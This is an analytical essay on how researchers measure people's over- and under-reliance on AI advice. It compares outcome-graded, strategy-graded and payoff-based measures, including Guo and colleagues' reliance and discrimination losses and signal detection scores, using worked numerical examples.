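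Hershey and Baron later criticized research on judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that such judgment is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study it without settling whether it is a bias. Similarly, when reliance is graded by outcome, a count of how often people accepted wrong advice is useful even if it doesn't prove that they chose badly.

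Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers studying language models to pay more attention to outcomes. People often ask these models for help with careers or relationships, where no answer is plainly correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking whether the person achieved their goal, days or weeks later if necessary. They define over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome, and under-reliance as not relying on the model and failing, when the person could have succeeded only by relying on it.

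Defining over-reliance and under-reliance by outcomes lets researchers measure them in tasks that have no answer key, but it makes luck matter more. A person who takes sensible career advice and then loses their job in a recession has over-relied by this definition. The two definitions are also uneven, because under-reliance requires that the model would have helped, but over-reliance does not require that the person would have done better without the model.

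In experiments, luck matters less as the number of cases grows. The ideal vet is right in 84% of disagreements on average. In a random set of 16 cases, chance typically moves this figure by about 9 percentage points in either direction, and in a set of 1,600 by about 1 point. Adding participants does not reduce this variation if they all see the same 16 cases. But two groups that see the same cases share the same luck, so most of it cancels out when a researcher compares them.

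The comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* illustrate this use. Adding explanations raised the share of correct final answers by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's overall verdict, and by 3.8 points among those who also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and technical details. The AI was equally accurate for all the groups, so differences in its accuracy do not explain the gains.

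Averaging removes only random variation. Over thousands of cases, the ideal vet's over-reliance rate would settle at 40%, not zero. A reader who sees a 40% rate in a published experiment can't tell whether the participants chose badly or did as well as anyone could have. Comparisons between groups also become unreliable if one group has harder cases or better information, because an ideal chooser's rate would then differ between the groups.

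### Strategy grades are still binary

Strategy grading takes luck out of the grade, but it still classes each choice as either appropriate or not. Suppose that on one X-ray the vet rejects advice with a 51% chance of being right, and on another rejects advice with a 99% chance. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting the advice lowers the vet's chance of being right from 51% to 49% in the first case and from 99% to 1% in the second. Each choice counts as one instance of under-reliance. Guo and colleagues object that binary measures ignore the size of the gap between the two sources, and this objection also applies to strategy-graded reliance.

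Biswas's over-reliance score, by contrast, has more than two grades but still depends on how the answer turned out. Accepting a partly correct answer counts half as much as accepting a wrong one. A researcher can therefore replace two grades with a scale without replacing outcomes with expectations, or do the reverse.

Fok and Weld's advice to rely on whoever is most likely to be right also considers the odds but not the stakes, which Edwards thought equally necessary. By this rule, the AI is a better source than the vet, even though always keeping the vet's own answers gave the higher payoff. To account for both the odds and the stakes, a researcher has to calculate the expected loss in payoff from each choice.

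## What a binary score leaves out

Guo and colleagues object to binary measures because these measures don't distinguish between two situations. In situation A, the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right. In situation B, one is much more likely to be right than the other. A person can wrongly follow or wrongly reject the AI's advice in either situation, and a score of "appropriate" or "inappropriate" doesn't show which situation the choice came from. Guo and colleagues consider over-reliance a bigger concern in B, so they propose measuring reliance on a continuous scale of payoffs.

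### The cost of a single choice

The cost of choosing the worse source is the absolute difference between the two expected payoffs:

cost = |expected payoff of following the AI − expected payoff of keeping the own answer|

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the expected payoff from an answer is the probability that it is right. The expected loss from choosing the answer less likely to be right is the difference between the two probabilities. When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right with probability p, the person is right with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is |1 − 2p|.

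At p = 0.49, following the AI counts as over-reliance and loses 0.02 points on average. At p = 0.51, following it is appropriate, and rejecting its advice loses 0.02 points on average. The grade reverses between these two values, but the AI's expected advantage only rises from −0.02 to 0.02. At p = 0.5, the advantage is zero, so following and rejecting the advice give the same expected score.

Rates calculated from these grades can also fail to show how much the person loses. Each row of the table below describes 100 disagreements on two-answer questions. The person has no way to tell the cases apart, so the best they can do is go with the better source every time. In each row, they go with the worse one instead.

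| What the person does | Own answer right | AI right | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | RAIR | RSR | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI (A) | 52 | 48 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Always follows the AI (B) | 90 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Always keeps the own answer (A) | 48 | 52 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Always keeps the own answer (B) | 10 | 90 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80 |

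The two people who always follow the AI have identical scores, although one loses 4 right answers and the other loses 80. The under-reliance scores of the two who always keep their own answers have the same problem.

Accuracy after initial disagreement distinguishes A from B, since it is 48% for A and 10% for B, but few of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it. The loss can't be calculated from this accuracy alone, because it also depends on how often the person's own answers were right.

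A continuous score can have the same fault. A researcher could measure how far a person's reliance level, the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI, is from the best possible level. In every row of the table, that distance is 100 percentage points, whether the person loses 4 answers or 80. Guo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which neither the person nor the AI has any useful information. Every reliance level from 0% to 100% then earns about the same poor payoff, so the distance from the best level is meaningless. They therefore distinguish measuring reliance in "action space", by what people do, from measuring it in "payoff space", by how much payoff people lose through their choices.

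### Unequal stakes

The gap between two probabilities gives the cost only if all errors are equally bad. In another invented example, a clinician thinks a patient is ill and the AI's advice is "healthy". The probability of illness is 0.2. Missing an illness costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. The expected costs are:

Following the AI: 0.2 × 9 = 1.8

Keeping the own answer: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

As with the vet's X-rays, the clinician should not follow the source that is more likely to be right. If following wrong advice does harm a and rejecting right advice does harm b, a person should follow the AI only if its chance of being right is above a / (a + b). This threshold is 50% when the two harms are equal. Here it is 90%, so the clinician should accept "healthy" only if the AI is more likely than that to be right.

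If the clinician keeps their own answer in 100 such disagreements, they raise 80 false alarms, for a total loss of 80. If they follow the AI, they miss 20 illnesses, for a total loss of 180. Yet keeping their own answer gives them an under-reliance rate of 100% and a RAIR of 0%. A researcher who took these scores as a reason to make clinicians follow the AI would more than double the loss.

The direction of the advice matters too. Suppose the AI's advice is "ill", the clinician thinks the patient is healthy, and the probability of illness is still 0.2. The AI is probably wrong, but following it has an expected loss of only 0.8, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 1.8. Over-reliance rates usually combine both directions. If two clinicians receive the same amount of wrong advice, and one accepts ten wrong reports of "healthy" while the other accepts ten wrong reports of "ill", their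 over-reliance rates are equal. But the first misses ten illnesses, for a loss of 90, and the second raises ten false alarms, for a loss of 10.

A researcher can account for stakes and still use a binary grade by calling a choice appropriate if it has the higher expected payoff. This would correct the verdicts above but would not show how large each mistake was. When the AI's advice is "healthy", following it is over-reliance whether the probability of illness is 0.11 or 0.9, but doing so lowers the expected payoff by 0.1 in the first case and by 8 in the second.

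### Recovering the loss from binary scores

With equal stakes, a researcher who has the counts behind RAIR and RSR can work out how many right answers the person gained or lost. Multiplying each rate by its denominator gives a number of answers:

change in right answers = (cases where only the AI is right × RAIR) − (cases where only the person is right × (1 − RSR))

For the person who always follows the AI, the formula gives 48 × 1 − 52 × 1 = −4 in situation A and 10 × 1 − 90 × 1 = −80 in situation B. The rates alone don't show this difference, because both are 1 in each situation.

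A binary score leaves out changes people make to answers that the AI agreed with. The vet who checked 100 X-rays had a RAIR of 70% from 20 cases and an RSR of 40% from 10, so the formula gives 20 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.6 = 8 more right answers. The vet's right answers actually rose from 70 to 77, because the vet also abandoned three answers that matched the AI's, two of them right and one wrong. On questions with more than two possible answers, a researcher would also have to count cases where the person and the AI gave different wrong answers and the person then found the right one.

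The formula also recovers the loss when one record contains both situations. Suppose a record has 200 disagreements, 100 like the first row of the table (A) and 100 like the second (B). One person follows the AI in all the A cases and none of the B cases, and another does the reverse. Keeping one's own answer is always the better choice, so strategy grading counts 100 instances of over-reliance for each person. Outcome grading distinguishes them, because the first accepts 52 of the 142 wrong recommendations (37%) and the second accepts 90 (63%). Applied to their RAIR and RSR, the formula gives losses of 4 and 80.

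Following the AI leads to a wrong answer more often in B than in A, so over many cases mistakes in B count for more in an outcome-graded score. When stakes are equal, Guo and colleagues' objection is therefore stronger against strategy-graded rates than against outcome-graded ones.

Researchers can make a similar calculation for experiments that don't record people's answers before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, on two-answer questions, the share of correct final answers equals the share of cases in which people follow correct advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. A researcher who knows the AI's accuracy, the final accuracy and the share of advice followed can therefore calculate how often people followed or overrode correct and wrong advice.

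*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment on used-car prices, shows why such shares are useful. Across all four groups, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The AI was correct in 75% of trials, so participants followed correct advice in 54.2% and wrong advice in 15.3%. Their final accuracy was 54.2% + 9.7% = 63.9%. Always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, the difference between 20.8 and 9.7.

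There was three times as much right advice as wrong, and about two thirds of the overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The rates alone make over-reliance look like the bigger problem, because participants followed 61% of the wrong advice and rejected 28% of the right advice. Guo and colleagues point to a similar contradiction in earlier experiments. People who did better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI did by itself, seemed to rely on it too little, yet researchers who used the conventional definition attributed most of the loss to over-reliance.

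Binary rates can also distinguish between errors that produce the same lost payoff. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two kinds of explanation, each of which leads to a final accuracy of 60%. With one kind, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right. With the other, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override is all right. Both groups fall 10 percentage points short of the AI, but the first has an over-reliance rate of 0% and an under-reliance rate of 57%, while the second has rates of 100% and 14%. A researcher who knew only the size of the loss could not tell which group should follow the AI more often.

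### What remains of the objection

The recovery formula answers part of Guo and colleagues' objection, but it needs the counts, and people often compare rates without them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with help from AI systems, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first. The paper calls under-reliance the larger error and recommends that designers target it.

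These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show which error led to more wrong answers. If the teams had 200 opportunities for help and were initially right on 800 questions, they would have missed about 8 right answers through under-reliance and lost about 14 through over-reliance. Over-reliance causes more wrong answers whenever initially right answers are at least 2.3 times as common as opportunities for help.

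*AI, Take the Wheel* also reports that the under-reliance rate rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer. How much harm this high rate did depends on how often such cases occurred. If the paper calculated it the same way as the overall rate of 3.9%, they made up at most 6% of the opportunities for help.

Denominators also change between an experiment and ordinary use. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was right half the time, although its general accuracy was 86%. The table applies the RAIR (29.59%) and RSR (71.87%) of participants who saw only the AI's prediction to 100 reviews at each level of AI accuracy. This assumes that people are right 55% of the time on their own and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's.

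| AI accuracy | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 22.5 | 27.5 | −1.1 |
| 86%, as in general | 38.7 | 7.7 | +9.3 |

The same RAIR and RSR correspond to a small loss in one setting and a substantial gain in the other. People might also behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the result would change even if their behavior stayed the same.

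When some errors are worse than others, a researcher needs more detailed counts. If a missed illness always means a loss of 9 and a false alarm always means a loss of 1, the researcher can calculate the total loss by counting the two kinds of error separately. This does not work if the stakes vary from case to case. Two loan officers might each approve five borrowers who default, but one might lose far more money because the loans were larger. The researcher would then need to know the payoff for every case.

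A researcher also cannot use the formula to judge a single choice. Following the AI once in situation A has an expected loss of 0.04 of a right answer, but the formula gives a gain or loss of one whole answer, depending on how the case turns out. It therefore doesn't help a researcher decide whether to warn a clinician who is about to accept advice, or tell them afterwards how serious a mistake it was.

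The formula also compares people with their own unaided answers, not with the best they could have achieved. In 100 disagreements, the AI alone is right in 80 and the vet alone in 20. The ideal vet, who follows the AI only on sharp images, has a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 60%, so the formula gives a gain of 80 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.4 = 64 right answers. A vet who always follows the AI gains 60. The formula doesn't show that 64 is the most anyone could gain from knowing how sharp the image is, or that the second vet missed 4 right answers. For the people who always followed the AI in situations A and B, it gave the full loss only because keeping their own answers was the best they could do.

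### Should over-reliance count for more?

Some researchers want to give over-reliance more weight because they expect it to do more harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) makes this argument about community health workers in rural India. A worker who rejects correct advice from a chatbot falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing. But if she acts on wrong advice, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

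Their experiment measured both errors. They showed 61 health workers mock chatbot conversations in which half the answers were deliberately wrong, and asked whether the workers would follow the advice. They worded some answers as stories from a fellow health worker and others as instructions from the health department. The table gives the results for questions where official guidance conflicted with local conditions, such as a family's resistance to a hospital birth.

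| Wording of the advice | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow health worker | 6.2% | 100% |
| Health department | 11.1% | 7.1% |

Wadhwa and colleagues recommend judging such chatbots by "calibrated trust", the share of right advice that people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. This score gives the two error rates equal weight, even though the researchers argue that over-reliance has worse consequences. It also leaves out how often the chatbot is right. If both errors are equally harmful, the fellow-worker wording does less harm only when the chatbot is right at least about 95% of the time. If following wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, that threshold rises to nearly 99%. These thresholds are rough, because 6.2% and 11.1% are only 1 answer out of 16 and 2 out of 18.

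Another way to give over-reliance more weight is to build the weight into a score. Schoeffer and colleagues discuss the F-score, which combines the share of followed advice that was right with the share of right advice that people followed. A version called F0.5 penalizes over-reliance more heavily:

F0.5 = 1.25 × right advice followed / (1.25 × right advice followed + wrong advice followed + 0.25 × right advice rejected)

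In the denominator, each piece of wrong advice followed counts four times as much as each piece of right advice rejected. This ratio is a convention and isn't based on the harm that either error causes in a particular task. The score also leaves out wrong advice that was rejected. Someone who rejects all 100 recommendations scores zero whether the AI was right 90 times or 10.

Researchers who give over-reliance a fixed extra weight treat it as the worse error in every case, whichever score they use. In their introduction, Wadhwa and colleagues give a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as an example of the harm that unclear or late guidance can do. A health worker who rejects correct advice to refer such a patient may cause this harm, so falling back on existing care is not always safe.

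Under-reliance can also do more harm than over-reliance simply because it has more opportunities to occur. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person could wrongly reject nine tenths of its recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues show that anyone who follows less than 80% of this AI's advice on two-answer questions must do worse than the AI alone. Someone who follows 79 of 100 recommendations overrides 21, and at most 10 of those can be wrong, so they can get at most 89 answers right.

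A payoff scale is a better way to express the belief that over-reliance does more harm. A researcher can assign large penalties to a wrong dose and a missed referral, and a small one to an unnecessary check-up, whether the person made the error by following the AI or by rejecting its advice. If over-reliance does more harm in a given task, the total will reflect that without an extra weight. The researcher still has to choose and defend the penalties, but readers can see them and recalculate the result with different ones.

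## Measuring reliance by lost payoff

Guo and colleagues measure reliance by comparing what a person earns with what an ideal chooser would earn on the same cases. They adapted this approach from research on charts. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone deciding whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Salting costs 10 if there is no frost, and not salting costs 100 if there is. The probability of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often.

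Someone who knows only the average probability, about 8%, should never salt, and loses 7.96 per night on average. Someone who can read each night's probability from a chart should salt on the two riskier kinds of night, and loses 5.69 on average. The chart therefore saves an ideal reader 2.27 per night, which is the most anyone can expect to gain from it. Guo and colleagues similarly ask how much a person could gain by looking at each case before deciding whether to follow the AI, and how much of that gain the person misses.

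### Choosing whose answer to submit

A vet looking at an X-ray has to decide whether the leg is broken. Guo and colleagues replace this task with a simpler one, in which the vet only chooses whether to submit their own answer or the AI's. The vet receives the payoff for the submitted answer, so a missed fracture can still reduce the payoff more than a false alarm does.

These measures assume that the person has their own judgment and consults the advice before choosing. Someone who never looks at the advice, or copies it without thinking, isn't weighing the two answers against each other, so their choices show little about how well they could.

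The reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person submits the AI's answer, is a conditional probability:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = advice | advice ≠ own answer)

In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on a series of two-answer questions. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The disagreements fall into four equally common types, and the person can see the type of each one.

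| Type of disagreement | AI right | Own answer right | Expected gain from following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cases | 90% | 10% | +0.80 |
| 60% cases | 60% | 40% | +0.20 |
| 45% cases | 45% | 55% | −0.10 |
| 10% cases | 10% | 90% | −0.80 |

The 45% cases resemble Guo and colleagues' situation A, which is close to a toss-up, and the 10% cases resemble their lopsided situation B.

### The baseline, the benchmark and the unit

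The rational baseline is the better of two simple policies:

baseline = max(expected payoff of always following the AI, expected payoff of always keeping the own answer)

Always following the AI earns (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.5125 per disagreement, and always keeping one's own answer earns 0.4875. The baseline is the higher of the two, 0.5125, which a person must beat to achieve complementary performance.

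The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of an ideal chooser who picks the better source in each case:

benchmark = average over all cases of max(expected payoff of following the AI, expected payoff of keeping the own answer), given what the person can see

The ideal chooser follows the AI in the 90% and 60% cases and keeps their own answer in the others. This earns (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.7375. The ideal reliance level is 50%, because they follow the AI in two of the four types of case.

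Even the ideal chooser gets about 26% of these disagreements wrong. Measuring people against an ideal chooser does not mean expecting them to behave like one, though *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* describes this misreading as common.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the unit of measurement:

unit = benchmark − baseline = 0.7375 − 0.5125 = 0.225

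Guo and colleagues call this the "value of rational complementation". It is the most a person can expect to gain by deciding case by case instead of always going with the better source. Dividing a person's gain over the baseline by this value gives a scale on which the baseline is 0 and the benchmark is 1. A person who earns 0.625 per disagreement scores 0.5, which is half of the possible gain.

The example leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree. Including them would change the baseline and the benchmark, but not a person's position on the scale, as long as people keep the answers that the AI agrees with. If disagreements made up a third of all cases, the unit would shrink to 0.075, and every loss would shrink by the same factor.

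### The best payoff at a given reliance level

A person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate the best payoff that anyone could earn at the person's own reliance level:

best payoff at level γ = highest expected payoff of any policy that follows the AI in a share γ of disagreements

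To find it, a researcher ranks the disagreements by the expected gain from following the AI, then follows the AI from the top down until the share reaches γ. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) uses the same ranking to divide work between people and an algorithm. It sorts cases by the person's probability of error minus the algorithm's, which equals the expected gain from following the AI when all errors are equally bad.

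| Reliance level | Where the best policy follows the AI | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nowhere | 0.4875 |
| 25% | 90% cases | 0.6875 |
| 50% | 90% and 60% cases | 0.7375 |
| 75% | 90%, 60% and 45% cases | 0.7125 |
| 100% | Everywhere | 0.5125 |

Raising the reliance level from 50% to 75% lowers the best payoff by 0.025. Raising it from 75% to 100% lowers the best payoff by 0.2, eight times as much. A researcher who measured only the distance from the ideal level would count these two steps as equal.

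Guo and colleagues calculate the best payoff for each participant and then average the results. Averaging reliance levels first could let opposite errors cancel out. If one participant follows the AI in 25% of disagreements and another in 75%, their average is the ideal 50%, but neither can reach the benchmark.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

The two losses divide the gap between the benchmark and the person's actual payoff:

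reliance loss = (benchmark − best payoff at the person's reliance level) / unit

discrimination loss = (best payoff at the person's reliance level − person's payoff) / unit

Reliance loss is the payoff a person would lose by following the AI as often as they do, even if they chose the best cases in which to follow it. Discrimination loss is the additional payoff they lose by choosing the wrong cases. The table applies both formulas to three people.

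| | Follows the AI in | Reliance level | Payoff | Best payoff at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal chooser | 90% and 60% cases | 50% | 0.7375 | 0.7375 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 1 | 90%, 60% and 45% cases | 75% | 0.7125 | 0.7125 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 90%, 60% and 10% cases | 75% | 0.5375 | 0.7125 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Person 3 | 45% and 10% cases | 50% | 0.2625 | 0.7375 | 0 | 2.11 |

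Person 2's reliance loss is (0.7375 − 0.7125) / 0.225 = 0.11, and their discrimination loss is (0.7125 − 0.5375) / 0.225 = 0.78. The two losses add up to 0.89, so Person 2 misses 89% of the possible gain but still does slightly better than someone who always follows the AI.

Person 3 follows the AI as often as the ideal chooser, but in exactly the wrong cases. A total loss above 1 means the person earns less than the baseline. Person 3 would do much better by always following the AI or always ignoring its advice.

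### What the binary rates show about the same people

A researcher can also calculate binary rates for these people. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only disagreements. On two-answer questions, its over-reliance rate is therefore 100% minus RSR, and its under-reliance rate is 100% minus RAIR. In 400 disagreements, 100 of each type, the AI is right 205 times and wrong 195 times.

| | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Choices of the worse source, out of 400 | Total loss in units |
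|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal chooser | 50/195 = 26% | 55/205 = 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Person 1 | 105/195 = 54% | 10/205 = 5% | 100 | 0.11 |
| Person 2 | 140/195 = 72% | 45/205 = 22% | 100 | 0.89 |
| Person 3 | 145/195 = 74% | 150/205 = 73% | 400 | 2.11 |

The ideal chooser's rates are well above zero, as we would expect from Biswas's result about well-informed choosers. Person 1's over-reliance rate is more than twice the ideal chooser's, although Person 1 gives only 10 fewer right answers in 400 disagreements. The difference in right answers is small because following the AI in the 45% cases means accepting 55 wrong recommendations but also 45 right ones. Person 1's very low under-reliance rate reflects those 45, but a researcher trying to reduce over-reliance might look only at the over-reliance rate.

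The two rates together show that Person 2 is worse than Person 1, because both are higher for Person 2. With the counts, they also give the exact payoff. Person 2 follows 160 right recommendations and rejects 55 wrong ones, for 215 right answers, or 0.5375 per disagreement. Strategy-graded reliance distinguishes less well between the two people in this example, because each chooses the worse source 100 times.

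The rates also don't show directly whether a person beats the baseline. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting more correct recommendations than one rejects, and rejecting more wrong ones than one accepts. Person 2 fails this test, accepting 140 wrong recommendations and rejecting only 55, but still achieves complementary performance.

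Campagner and colleagues found a similar case in a study of clinicians assessing ulcerative colitis. When correct advice contradicted the clinicians, they rejected it 345 times and accepted it 174 times. Their final accuracy was still 84%, compared with 83% for their own answers and 80% for the AI's.

Passing the test isn't enough for complementary performance either. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, and a person accepts 60% of the right advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice. They pass the test because they accept more right advice than they reject and reject more wrong advice than they accept. But they give only 48 + 12 = 60 right answers, while always following the AI would give 80.

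### Where the costly mistakes appear

Persons 1 and 2 each make one kind of mistake. Person 1 follows the AI in the 45% cases, where the AI and the person are almost equally likely to be right. Person 2 follows it in the 10% cases, where the person's own answer is nine times as likely to be right. Guo and colleagues use this contrast to criticize binary measures, and their framework does distinguish the two people, with a total loss of 0.11 for Person 1 and 0.89 for Person 2.

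But the reliance losses are identical. The whole difference between a minor case of over-reliance and a serious one appears as discrimination loss. A reader who took "reliance loss" to mean the payoff lost to over-reliance or under-reliance would conclude that Persons 1 and 2 over-rely equally badly.

This happens because, for a fixed set of cases, reliance loss depends only on how often a person follows the AI. It is calculated as if anyone who follows the AI too often does so in the cases where that causes the least harm. At a reliance level of 75%, those are the 45% cases. Person 2 handled those cases correctly, so Person 2's reliance loss of 0.11 comes from a mistake that Person 2 did not make.

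Serious mistakes add to reliance loss only when a person follows the AI so often that even a perfect judge who followed it equally often would have to make some of them. Someone who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0. Someone who flips a coin in every disagreement has an expected payoff of 0.5, a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 1.06. Neither person uses any information about the case, but only the second has a discrimination loss, so discrimination loss is not a pure measure of how well a person can tell good advice from bad.

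Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a measure of that ability. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to the acceptance of advice. On two-answer questions, their hit rate is the same as RAIR, and their false-alarm rate is 100% minus RSR. From these they calculate a person's discrimination ability, d′, and response bias, c:

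d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(hit rate) + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a negative c means they tend to accept advice whatever its quality.

| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal chooser | 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Person 1 | 1.56 | −0.88 |
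| Person 2 | 0.20 | −0.68 |
| Person 3 | −1.27 | −0.02 |

The pattern resembles that from Guo and colleagues' formulas. Persons 1 and 2 lean towards accepting advice, Person 2 barely distinguishes right advice from wrong, and Person 3 has almost no bias but prefers wrong advice. The coin-flipper has a d′ of zero, as it should. Berger and colleagues' measures need only the binary rates, so a researcher does not have to estimate how likely the AI was to be right in each case.

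However, Person 1 has a higher d′ than the ideal chooser but earns less. The formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong advice follows two bell curves of equal width, which the four types in the example do not. d′ and c also don't measure how much payoff a person loses. The same lean towards accepting advice can help when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurt when it is less accurate.

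### Over-reliance redefined

Guo and colleagues define a person as over-relying if their reliance level is above the ideal chooser's, and under-relying if it is below. The payoffs determine the ideal level, but the comparison has only three possible results: too high, too low or equal. Persons 1 and 2 both over-rely by 25 percentage points.

By this definition, Person 3 neither over-relies nor under-relies. Yet Person 3 follows the AI's advice whenever they should reject it and rejects it whenever they should follow it. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, and by that standard Person 3 has the highest over-reliance rate of the three.

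The framework therefore redefines over-reliance instead of measuring the usual concept on a continuous scale. Over-reliance usually describes single choices, which can be counted or weighted by the payoff lost. Guo and colleagues use the term for how often a person follows the AI overall. Their continuous measures are the two losses, and neither is the payoff lost by following advice that should be rejected.

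A researcher could calculate that loss from the same probabilities. Adding up regret separately for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice, then dividing each total by the unit, gives the following figures.

| | Loss from following advice that should be rejected | Loss from rejecting advice that should be followed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Person 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
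| Person 3 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.11 |

The totals are the same as before, but they are split differently between over-reliance and under-reliance. Person 2 now loses eight times as much payoff from over-reliance as Person 1, which seems right given the contrast between situations A and B. Person 3 has a large loss of each kind.

There is a good reason to treat reliance as a general tendency all the same. Signal detection theory also separates a person's overall standard from their ability to tell cases apart, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it to define over-reliance when people check AI-assisted work for errors. A checker has to decide how suspicious a statement must look before they correct it. The best threshold is:

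threshold = [Pr(true) / Pr(error)] × [(value of leaving a true statement + cost of changing one) / (value of correcting an error + cost of missing one)]

The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be if a statement is an error than if it is true before the checker should correct it. Suppose that 90% of statements are true, missing an error loses 9 units of payoff, changing a true statement loses 1, and correct decisions gain nothing. The threshold is then 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the checker should correct any statement for which the evidence is even slightly more likely if it is an error. If both mistakes lose the same amount, the threshold is 9. Over-reliance, in this account, means accepting too many statements given the stakes. A person can do that and still be very good at ranking statements by how likely they are to be errors.

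Separating the two losses also suggests different remedies. Guo and colleagues argue that people with a large reliance loss may need a better idea of how accurate the AI is overall. If most of the loss comes from discrimination, people need help recognizing when the AI is likely to fail.

But reducing the reliance loss does not necessarily improve decisions. Suppose a researcher tells Person 2 to follow the AI less often, and they respond by rejecting a random third of the advice they used to accept. Their reliance level falls to the ideal 50% and their reliance loss to zero, but their payoff also falls, from 0.5375 to 0.5208. If they instead stop following the AI in the 60% cases, their payoff falls to 0.4875. They gain only if they reject more of the advice in the 10% cases.

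Person 2 would thus not gain 0.11, the size of their reliance loss, by correcting their reliance level alone. Only someone who already chose the right cases could be sure of a gain equal to their reliance loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, efforts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

### When the unit is close to zero

Both losses have the unit as their denominator, so they become very large when the benchmark is only slightly above the baseline. Suppose the AI is right 90%, 60%, 55% and 48% of the time in the four types of disagreement. Always following it earns 0.6325, and the ideal chooser, who rejects its advice only in the 48% cases, earns 0.6425, so the unit is 0.01.

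A person who also rejects the advice in the 55% cases earns 0.6175. They lose 0.025 per disagreement, the same as Person 1, but their reliance loss is 2.5 instead of 0.11. It is higher only because there was less to gain by choosing case by case.

If the benchmark and the baseline are equal, the losses are undefined, because the lost payoff is divided by zero. This happens whenever one source is at least as good as the other in every case that the person can tell apart. It also happens in Guo and colleagues' extreme case, where neither source has any useful information and the lost payoff is close to zero, as they intend.

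The same problem arises in the simplest version of situations A and B, where the person cannot tell any of the disagreements apart. Someone who always follows the AI loses 0.04 per disagreement in A and 0.80 in B, but the baseline equals the benchmark in each situation, so a researcher cannot express either loss in units. The undivided losses still show the difference between A and B, and here the formulas attribute them to reliance because the person follows the AI in every case.

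A small unit can also indicate a problem with the experiment's design. Guo and colleagues consider an experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance if one source is almost always better, because even an ideal chooser could hardly achieve it. Participants may also have little reason to attend carefully. In the car park example, Wu and colleagues suppose that each night paid one dollar minus one cent for every point lost. They calculate that an ideal participant would earn 92.0 cents per night without the chart and 94.3 cents with it, so ignoring the chart would lose the participant only 2.3 cents per night.

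A loss in units is the share of the possible gain that a person missed, while a loss in payoff is how much payoff their choices lost them. A researcher comparing two experiments needs both, along with the size of the unit, because a loss of 0.5 units can be a large payoff loss in one experiment and almost none in the other.

### Only two losses

Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can have more than one cause. A person might misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or how likely they are to be right themselves, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these errors. Telling the person about the AI's accuracy would help with the first, and giving them feedback on their own answers would help with the second.

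Guo and colleagues describe discrimination loss as the loss from failing to tell cases where the AI is better from cases where the person is better. Person 3 separates these cases perfectly but makes the wrong choice in all of them.

A method from the earlier work on charts can detect this. Wu and colleagues ask what an ideal chooser would do who knew only which choice the person had made. The AI is right 27.5% of the time when Person 3 follows its advice and 75% of the time when Person 3 rejects it. The ideal chooser would therefore reverse all of Person 3's choices and earn 0.7375, the full benchmark.

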